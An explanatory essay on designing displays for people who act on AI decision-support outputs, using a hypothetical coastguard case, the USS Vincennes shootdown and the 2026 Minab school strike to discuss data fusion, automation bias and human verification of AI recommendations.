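# Designing interfaces for people who make decisions with AI outputs

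## What does an operator need from a display of AI outputs?

A decision support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, child welfare agencies use them to score reports made by telephone, and armed forces use them to assemble a picture of a battlefield, as the US military does with its Maven Smart System. The operator is the person who decides or acts based on what the system shows, such as a radiologist, a social worker, a plant controller or an officer on watch. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, these systems appeal to military commanders because commanders need to combine a lot of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions from it. Emergency doctors have much the same need.

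Even when a model is accurate, its operator needs a way to catch its errors. CSET advises commanders to consider the human and the machine as a single system with its own capabilities and limits. Suppose a detector is right 95 times in 100. If its five errors look exactly like its 95 correct outputs on the screen, the operator cannot tell them apart and can do little more than approve the outputs. Whether the operator can catch the errors depends largely on the display.

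### A flagged vessel

In a hypothetical case, a coastguard officer is watching a chart of about three hundred ships at 2:10 a.m. Software has outlined one of them, a 90-metre cargo ship, in red and labelled it "suspicious". The officer can radio the ship, request another satellite image, send the station's only patrol boat, or do nothing.

Clicking on the ship opens its object record, the platform's single entry for a real-world object, which combines several data sources and model outputs. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course to others nearby through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the record shows that this ship's AIS transponder stopped transmitting at 23:40. Coastal radar, which does not need the crew's cooperation, has tracked an unidentified contact on the same heading since 00:30. A satellite image from 01:05 shows two hulls close together. A model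 has matched the ship to the radar contact and one of the hulls, and has classified the encounter as a probable cargo transfer at sea.

The components already exist in maritime surveillance. *How the Coast Guard is making sense of data* (Murray, 2025) describes Minotaur, a tool that fuses sensor data and tracks vessels. The US Coast Guard has long used it on aircraft and is now extending it to its ships. Drones with software that detects surface craft in video have already flown from its cutters. The US Navy has contracted the satellite company Vantor to find "dark" vessels, which do not broadcast truthfully or at all. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific*, Vantor finds them by combining satellite radar, optical images, AIS and AI. A Vantor executive told DefenseScoop that the AI helps the operator find what matters much faster,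 but this is a vendor's description, and it holds only if the software picks out the vessels that matter.

A vessel that an AI system flags may often have done nothing wrong. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of behaviour that AIS-based detectors look for: leaving the expected route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, a close approach between two vessels, and entry into a forbidden zone. Only the last is plainly an offence. The AIS data are also less reliable than they look on a chart. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reports that a simple check for impossible jumps between consecutive AIS positions finds a large number of "jumping" vessels, and that some of these records carry placeholder identity numbers. Two ships that transmit the same number can look like one ship jumping back and forth.

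A ship's AIS transponder takes its position from the ship's own GPS receiver, so a false satellite signal makes the ship appear in the wrong place on everyone else's screen, as Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* explains. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes ships that appeared to sail in circles while lying still. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that satellite navigation interference affected roughly 1,100 ships and that some shipping companies respond by switching AIS off. Interference also occurs outside war zones. Off the Polish coast, it was present for 11.39 percent of June 2026, or close to two hours and forty minutes a day, according to Kusier's *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts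 and the shadow fleet* (2026).

A ship's transponder may be silent because the ship is smuggling or because a cautious captain has a bad GPS signal. The title of a September 2026 news item in The Maritime Executive shows what a false output can lead to: *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### From output to decision

The officer's screen can carry several kinds of AI output, and they differ in how much they leave out.

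- A detection marks something as present: two hulls in this image.
- A score attaches a number to a property: 0.87 for "suspicious". A bare 0.87 might be a probability, or it might be a point on a scale with no meaning outside the model.
- A ranking puts objects in order: this ship is second of thirty-one. The order hides whether second place was a close thing, and it hides everything below the cut.
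- A summary turns the record into a few sentences, which nowadays a language model usually writes.
- A recommendation names an action: send the patrol boat.

These outputs depend on one another. If the model matched the wrong radar contact to the silent ship, the score, rank, summary and recommendation all describe a vessel that does not exist, and the operator could not detect the error from the recommendation alone.

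*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can set the degree of automation separately at each stage. In the coastguard's case, the platform gathers almost all the information (radar, AIS, images) and does most of the analysis (matching, scoring, ranking). At the choice stage, it could list every available action, narrow the list to a few, or propose just one. It could also dispatch the boat unless the officer objects within thirty seconds, which would go beyond decision support.

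Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Even automating an early stage, such as analysis, can have this effect. A filter that reduces three hundred ships to thirty-one leaves the choice to the officer, but it determines which 269 ships will get little or no attention that night.

The framework describes the machine's share of the work. For the human share, designers commonly use situation awareness, a concept from aviation research that the engineer Mica Endsley developed into a full model in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The officer perceives a silent transponder, a radar contact and two hulls. Understanding means working out whether these indicate smuggling, a refuelling stop or two ships passing by chance. Projection means estimating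 where the ship will be in an hour and whether the patrol boat can reach it before it leaves territorial waters.

Software can offer something at every level, but its reliability varies widely. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Course and speed give a decent estimate of the ship's position at 03:10, but not of its crew's intentions. A display that shows both predictions as equally certain misleads the officer about the second.

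Critics say that situation awareness can become a circular explanation, in which an operator's error is blamed on a failure of awareness and the error itself is the evidence of that failure. This is a fair criticism of accident reports, but it matters less for design. Designers can use the three levels as a checklist, provided they remember that awareness is a state of the operator, who may take in none of the information even when the screen displays all three levels.

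### Following too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right, as when a coastguard officer who has had four false alarms in a week ignores a fifth that correctly identifies a smuggler. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. People can underrely on a machine because it has made errors before or because they overestimate their own abilities. Overreliance is typically unintentional, since few operators set out to hand over their responsibility.

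Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it, can lead to overreliance. Suppose the radar track shows that the flagged ship never slowed below eleven knots, which makes a cargo transfer very unlikely. The track is in the record, but the officer has already read "suspicious" and overlooks it. Automation bias also occurs when the software fails to flag a vessel and the officer, relying on the flags, never looks at it.

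The tendency is hard to spot because it does no visible harm on nights when the software is right. With the detector from earlier, an officer who accepts every flag will be correct 95 times in 100 without ever telling a good flag from a bad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People may distrust a system and still have to use it. Appropriate reliance, as the paper defines it, requires the operator to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A design that only makes operators trust the system more will reduce underreliance but may well increase overreliance. The officer needs something on the screen that looks different when the flag is wrong.

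### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, makes the classic case against relying on the officer's experience to deal with errors. It argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including abnormal situations, which are the hard ones.

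An operator who supervises an automatic system gets less practice than one who controls the process by hand. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge that people seldom retrieve becomes harder to retrieve. The operator also knows less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation. They must act on minimal information when something has probably gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

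Monitoring is no easier. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty. She called the monitoring task impossible because, if a computer is installed where human judgement is not good enough, the human has no clear standard for judging its decisions.

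The problem of lost practice applies to the coastguard almost unchanged. An officer who opens only flagged records will get worse at reading raw radar, which they need when the flags are wrong. The problem of the impossible task applies less fully, because Bainbridge was thinking of decisions that can be fully specified, which a computer then makes faster and by more exact criteria. Whether a ship is suspicious cannot be fully specified, and the officer can also use information the model may never have had, such as a radio call to the ship or a colleague's knowledge of the local fishing fleet. The officer can therefore check a flag if they can see what it is based on. Bainbridge similarly concluded that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, and work at a pace they can keep up with, even when this is technically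 less efficient.

### Three aims that conflict

The officer's display should therefore be coherent, showing the radar, AIS and image data for a ship as one ship. It should also let the officer question an output and reach the data and reasoning behind it. The degree to which a display allows this is its interrogability. Finally, the display should avoid information overload, which occurs when people receive more information than they can process in time and make worse or slower decisions as a result.

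Coherence and interrogability conflict when sources disagree. Suppose a ship's last AIS position and its radar position are six miles apart. Showing a single icon keeps the chart easy to read but hides the disagreement, which may be the most important fact in the record. The operator would see the disagreement if the display showed two icons, but with three hundred ships the chart would become cluttered.

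The conflict between interrogability and overload is harder to avoid, because every added detail makes checking easier but also fills the screen. In an invented example, the officer looks at 200 records during a watch and doubts ten of them. Printing the source and age of every fact on the front of each record saves two minutes of searching in each doubtful case, or twenty minutes in all. If the extra lines take twenty seconds to read on each record, they add more than an hour of reading to the watch.

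Putting the evidence behind a click works for an officer who already doubts the flag, but automation bias is largely a failure to doubt it. Bainbridge held that operators should not have to page between displays for information that belongs to one decision, which argues for showing the evidence up front. But she also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse more than they help, which argues against crowding the display.

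Time pressure makes all of this worse. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Wants "Maritime Domain Dominance"* (2025) describes a plan to give every Coast Guard unit the same picture and to shorten the interval between detecting a threat and acting on it. Operators have to check the AI's outputs within that interval. The time and effort this takes, called the verification cost, can cancel the benefit of the AI. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which operators performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

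## How should data from many sources become one picture of an object?

At 2:10 a.m., the coastguard officer sees an object record that the platform has already assembled from raw radar returns, satellite images and AIS messages. Combining them required guesses at several points. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) also includes coherence, interrogability and a manageable amount of information as aims. Palantir is the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, so this is a vendor's account of what good software would do. Meeting all three aims is hard because a record looks most coherent when the platform has hidden its guesses.

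To build the record, a platform matches entries about the same ship, merges their properties, attaches model outputs, links the ship to other objects, and then draws the result on a chart or page.

### Matching the entries

Identity numbers are not enough to match entries, because two ships can transmit the same number and a radar contact carries none. The platform has to compare position, time, course and size, score each pair of entries, and join the pairs that score above some threshold. If the threshold is low, the platform will sometimes join entries for different ships and give the officer a record of a vessel that does not exist. If it is high, the platform will sometimes split one ship into two records, each with half the evidence, and neither may look worth opening.

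False matches also spread. Suppose the platform joins the radar contact to the silent ship and separately joins a hull in the satellite image to the same ship. The contact and the hull are then in one record, though the platform never compared them with each other.

The officer therefore needs to see that a match is a judgement. The interface could mark a doubtful match with a dashed outline and show the evidence beside it ("same heading, 50-minute gap between signals"), along with a command to separate the entries again. That command works only if the platform kept the original entries instead of overwriting them when it merged them.

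### Three reports of one ship

Let the sources in the flagged ship's record report the following. The distances run along the ship's course from its last AIS position.

| Source | Time of observation | Report | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 23:40 | Identity and position, sent by the ship | 0 nautical miles |
| Satellite image | 01:05 | Two hulls close together | 34 nautical miles |
| Coastal radar | 02:10 | Unidentified contact, steady at 12 knots | 30 nautical miles |

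If the platform keeps the newest value, the officer sees one icon at the radar position, labeled "probable cargo transfer". The position may well be right, but the label came from the image, which recorded a different place at an earlier hour, and the screen doesn't show that. The rule can also favor older data if the software sorts by time of arrival. If the image took an hour to download and process, it arrived after 02:00 and will rank above a radar reading from 01:50.

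A platform that keeps the most authoritative value needs a separate ranking of sources for each property, because a source can be good for one property and poor for another. AIS is a decent source for a ship's name but a poor one for its position when somebody is jamming GPS, whereas radar gives a good position and no name. If an agency ranks AIS highest for every property because only AIS names the ship, the icon stays where the ship was two and a half hours ago, and the patrol boat goes to the wrong place.

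Suppose the platform shows all three reports with their times. The radar contact has covered 30 miles in two and a half hours at 12 knots, so it could be the ship. To be the ship, the hull would have had to cover 34 miles in 85 minutes, which is 24 knots and implausible for a small cargo vessel. Radar was also already tracking the contact at 01:05, when it was only 17 miles along the course. The contact and the hull were therefore 17 miles apart at that moment, although they appear to be four miles apart on a chart without times.

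At most one of them is the flagged ship. The officer cannot be sure which, since the last AIS position may be false, but can now see that the record contains a bad match and that the cargo transfer may not have involved this ship. It would be sensible to make a radio call or get a new image before sending the station's only boat.

To keep the chart readable, the platform can draw one icon for a set of reports and split it only if no single ship could have produced them all. The officer then sees ordinary differences between sensors only after opening the record.

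### Ages and gaps

Each fact needs its own date. A single "last updated" time on a record is misleading because every radar sweep resets it, so the record can read "updated 02:10" when the owner's name dates from 2019. (The next section examines the 2026 strike on Minab, in Iran, which involved an outdated record.) Some facts also go out of date faster than others. A ship's position is stale within minutes, but its length stays correct for decades unless somebody rebuilds the ship. A display that greys out everything older than a day would make the length look doubtful and a two-hour-old position look current.

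Gaps are harder to show because an empty radar field can mean that the radar swept the area and found nothing, that the radar was broken, or that the ship was out of range. Only the first is evidence about the ship. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found that much of the data that decision support systems need for military planning exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026) describes obstacles to sharing data between allies, including incompatible networks and political limits. The record should therefore list each source whose expected data did not arrive, with the reason if the platform has it.

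### Labels, links and the chart

The platform next attaches model outputs. "90 metres" may come from a measurement, "known smuggler" from a colleague who typed it two years ago, and "probable cargo transfer" from a classifier. If all three appear in the same type and colour, the officer cannot tell how much to trust each one. A less obvious problem is that one opinion can look like two when people and models share a field. An analyst may see the model's "suspicious", agree, and enter the same word.

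If the officer separates the hull from the ship, the label "probable cargo transfer" no longer has a basis, and the platform should withdraw or recompute it. To do this, the platform must store which inputs went into each output. Later sections cover the tools that let an operator trace an output back to its inputs.

When one object looks suspicious, links lead users to suspect the objects connected to it. A link might mean that a company owns two ships, that it owned them until last spring, or that the ships once passed within 500 metres of each other. If the interface drew all three as identical lines, a chance encounter would look like a business relationship, so each link needs a type and a date.

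Finally, the chart shows all of this as a symbol at a single point. A point works well for a radar position from ten seconds ago. But a ship that went silent at 23:40 and can make 14 knots could be anywhere within 35 nautical miles of its last known position by 02:10, so a circle of that radius, minus any land, would represent it more accurately. Three hundred such circles would clutter the chart, but the officer could display one by selecting the ship.

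### Ecological interface design

The circle is a small example of a much older idea. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) deals with nuclear plants and similar systems, where the worst accidents come from events that neither operators nor designers foresaw. Designers used to list possible faults and work out what information each one called for, but that method cannot help with a fault missing from the list.

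Their alternative starts from constraints, the relationships that hold whenever a system works normally. For example, water that flows into a tank must stay there or flow out. A fault breaks at least one such relationship, and an operator can notice the break only by seeing every quantity in that relationship. Nobody knows beforehand which relationship will break, so the interface should show all the ones that matter to the system's goals. In the vessel example, the constraint is that a ship cannot be in two places at once, and the quantities are two positions and two times. If the display leaves out the times, the officer cannot see that anything is wrong.

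Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints in an abstraction hierarchy. For a process plant it has five levels: the plant's purposes, the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as cooling, the components and their connections, and the components' location and appearance. Operators can start at the top with a purpose the plant is failing to meet and work down to the components that serve it. The framework adds three rules for the display: operators should act directly on what they see, each constraint should have its own consistent visual cue, and the whole hierarchy should be visible so that operators don't have to remember it.

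Cues matter because experienced people rely on them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, operators judged the amount of cooling water by the level in one vessel, the pressuriser, which was normally a reliable guide. Once the coolant began to boil, the level no longer reflected the amount of water, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was plenty. A silent transponder is a similar cue for the coastguard, but it means much less on a night of heavy GPS interference, so the display should show the interference next to the silent transponder.

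Vicente and Rasmussen report an experiment that used DURESS, a simulated heating plant with two reservoirs. One interface showed component settings and the variables operators were supposed to control. The other added quantities from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Theoretical experts and novices watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the values and diagnosed the plant's state. Some sequences were normal, some contained a fault, and some violated the laws of physics. The participants had no formal training, no feedback and no list of faults.

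Diagnosis was better with the fuller interface, mainly among the experts. People who remembered the higher-level quantities well also tended to diagnose well, but memory for the physical settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. These results support showing the relationships as well as the raw readings. They are much weaker evidence about how to draw them, because the two interfaces showed different information. They also don't establish how much such a display helps people who lack the theory.

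This approach has limits for object records. Designers can display only the constraints they know, and sensor noise will make some constraints look broken when they are not, so a poorly chosen threshold would repeatedly split icons by mistake. As of 1992, nobody had systematically tested the approach outside process control. Researchers have since applied it in other safety-critical fields, and *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that their work raised several usability concerns and misconceptions. The approach is useful for exposing impossible matches, but it helps less with judging what a crew intends, since physical constraints don't rule out intentions such as smuggling.

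### The proximity compatibility principle

Vicente and Rasmussen say more about what an operator needs to see than about where to put it. Wickens and Carswell (1995) offer a separate theory of layout in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*. They argue that displays that serve a common task or mental operation should be close together in "perceptual space". Two readings are close in this sense if they are near each other on the screen, share a colour or format, or form a single object, as in an aircraft's artificial horizon, which shows pitch and bank with one moving line.

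Under the same principle, when a task requires a single value, it is better to show that value separately, because neighbouring values distract. The coastguard therefore needs more than one view. A fused icon works well for seeing where the ship is now but very poorly for checking whether the radar is right, because the officer has to separate the radar data from the other sources.

*Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) tested the principle in three experiments on aircraft stalls. Participants monitored several flight indicators and either predicted how likely a stall was, which meant combining indicators, or recalled the value of one. The experiments varied how close the relevant indicators were to each other and whether they shared a colour.

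Colour behaved as the principle predicts, but spatial distance did not. The distance between relevant and irrelevant indicators mattered most in both tasks. Packing the important facts into a tight block may therefore help little if the block also holds the ship's flag, tonnage and port of registry. It would be better to give the positions and times a common colour and clear the space around them. The experiments tested a handful of cockpit indicators, so the result is a good starting point for a ship's record but still needs to be tested there.

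### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system in the world, and its radar tracked the airliner correctly for the roughly seven minutes from takeoff to impact. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows how the crew formed a false picture of the airliner despite having accurate data.

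It began when one operator's device wrongly matched a military code to the airliner. Warships send aircraft a radio query, and a transponder replies with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout, but the device listened for replies from a fixed area that the operator had to move by hand. After selecting the airliner at takeoff, the operator left that area over the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force also used, for almost ninety seconds. The device then picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and showed it as though the airliner had sent it. The ship's central computer never attached that code to the airliner.

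Three minutes after takeoff, someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he endorsed the report. One person had entered the label based on another person's reading of a misdirected device, but the captain could not see any of this from the label. When an officer called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the F-14 identification was not changed.

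Accounts differ on the track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history for the US Navy, the computer had meanwhile given 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 inquiry does not give this explanation. It found that no two aircraft shared a number on the data link during the period and that no tracks were mixed up on the link.

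One detail in its timeline fits Cox's version. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then was an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, when the airliner's recorded speed was about 380. The similar speeds are suggestive, but the timeline does not show whether the distant aircraft was descending. Whether or not Cox is right, a platform should not reassign an old number to a new object while people may still be using it, and a query under the old number should return the right record or a warning.

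In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator gave false reports that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing steadily and would reach 13,500 feet. The large screens showed course, speed and range but could not show altitude in real time. To see altitude, an officer had to read a small text readout on a console, which also listed the track number, codes, bearing, range and other data. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry thought it possible that the operator had confused altitude with range, which was falling. That would be the kind of interference from a neighbouring number that worried Andre and Wickens.

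The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested also showing "ascending" or "descending", which would spare officers from comparing successive altitudes. He also wanted the vital data in one place, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep switching between displays.

The air corridor got less attention. It was twenty miles wide, and the airliner was well inside it, a little over three miles from the centre. The air defence officer's screen showed the corridor as a single line. The captain took the aircraft's distance from the centre as a sign that it was not commercial. He reasoned that airliners usually kept to the centre, so showing the corridor's two edges might not have changed his mind, but it would have shown the actual limits. Crowe considered the corridor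 a minor point because an attacker could use it too.

It is unclear how much a better display would have helped. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the matter, because even at 13,000 feet the aircraft was low enough to attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The inquiry's medical advisers emphasised stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously bend the data to fit. There is good evidence for their view. The air defence officer had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him but did not look, because he trusted the people reporting to him. Putting the altitude on the large screen would have made the contradiction harder to miss, but he would still have had to notice it.

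The frigate USS Sides was nearby and had much simpler equipment. Its commander saw a steady climb and no military radar emissions, and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had the better picture.

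## How did an outdated record pass through a modern targeting system?

After the Vincennes disaster, Admiral Crowe wanted the vital data in one place, and the Maven Smart System largely provides that. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. US records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and officials say the target had gone through Maven.

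### What Maven shows its users

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of Maven. It draws on demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Maven's interface is built around a map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources, and the number has since grown. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for potential targets, and the interface draws a yellow box around each one. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

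In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, orders a strike and watches the result in the same window. To choose how to strike, the user compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

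In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than two thousand. But this comparison measures productivity, and a wrong target moves through the interface as quickly as a right one. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no accuracy figures.

The yellow boxes probably had little to do with Minab. They mark things a model has just found in video, whereas the Minab site was a fixed place with an entry in a database. CSIS reproduces a partial list of Maven's capabilities, which ranges from battlespace management to generative AI but does not include a check for outdated intelligence.

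### The record and the school

Satellite images show how the site changed. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (Harici, 2026), a Turkish outlet's summary of a CNN investigation, describes a 2013 image in which the school and the IRGC base share one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings in a 2018 image. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

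Information about what happened inside the US military comes mainly from anonymous officials. They say the official target database, MIDB, kept the old military label. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, so the people who prepared the strike never saw the note. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

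The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the pitch were already there. Newer imagery would have helped, but the old image may have been enough for someone asking whether the site was still a base. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

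### The first day

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. Planners could spend longer than 86 seconds reviewing each target because they worked in parallel and had prepared their lists in advance, but officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

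Before the war, analysts had thousands of entries to update and could not finish. CNN's sources said the analysts put moving targets and immediate threats to US forces first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for finding targets, because missile launchers can move, but it is poor for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its recorded location stays correct.

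Several checks could still have stopped the strike. The following table combines anonymous accounts of what happened with former officers' descriptions of normal practice.

| Check | Who carries it out | Reported result in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic warning that an entry is out of date | Senior officers who approve targets | Commanders bypassed the warnings |
| Target vetting, an optional test of the intelligence behind a target | Intelligence staff | Unclear whether it took place |
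| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Human reviewers, who can request a software comparison of images | Unclear whether anyone requested one |
| Civilian harm review | Specialist teams | None before the launch |

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., at the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh that seems to have struck the school. According to later accounts, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

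Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media reported the higher figure, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower figure is the Minab prosecutor's final count, as given in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), and includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. American outlets have printed several totals in between, often citing Iranian officials. Torpey gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

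### The warnings

CNN's report about the warnings matters most for interface design. Its three sources said the database used to develop targets displayed messages that some intelligence was years out of date and needed another check. A senior officer had to approve a site before it could join a strike list. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that commanders went ahead for "expediency", and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, the officers who approved the target had the warning they needed.

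The officials Bloomberg cited describe a different failure, saying that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven itself to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Both accounts can be true. The warnings may have appeared in the database but not in Maven, or the people who relied on Maven may not have been the ones who approved the list. It is unclear from the reports which happened. In either case, the missing flag in Maven could mean that the record had passed a check or that no software had checked it. An operator who assumed it had passed would have had less reason to look at the date.

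These staff apparently trusted Maven to do a job that nobody had assigned to it. This kind of overreliance is less familiar than following a bad recommendation, but it has the same effect.

### The unreleased report

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, told the Senate that a US bomb may have destroyed the school, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said in May the investigation was "coming to an end". President Trump at first blamed Iran and later conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause.

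The Pentagon had opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Lawmakers say the investigating officer, who came from outside CENTCOM, submitted a first version in April. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of a strike review, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

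In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not release the investigation's findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had apparently not published the findings by early December. Until it does, outsiders cannot check how the investigators established overreliance or how much weight they gave it.

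### Who should have noticed?

In March, long before the investigators' findings leaked, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the Minab compound was a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the US had built up over decades. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought software was unlikely to have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

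Their first argument is a good reason to doubt that a model came up with the target, but other reports suggest that one may have. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear and quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime". The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an old database can supply a candidate target that newer software then ranks.

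The second argument is a weak defense of the software, because staff might have assumed that a program that could have found the school was already checking for one.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault, and two people familiar with the contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. That may well be a correct reading of the contracts, but it leaves open why some users believed otherwise and whether anything on the screen would have corrected them.

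After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Their addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault. Operators need to know how many errors the functions miss before depending on them. Otherwise they could go from mistakenly believing that Maven checks for old data to mistakenly believing that it catches all of it.

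Other critics hold the institution responsible, regardless of what the software did. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. By the mission's reasoning, the attacker has the duty to verify and does not transfer it to the vendor by buying a platform. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

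*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for moving faster from data to strike without requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

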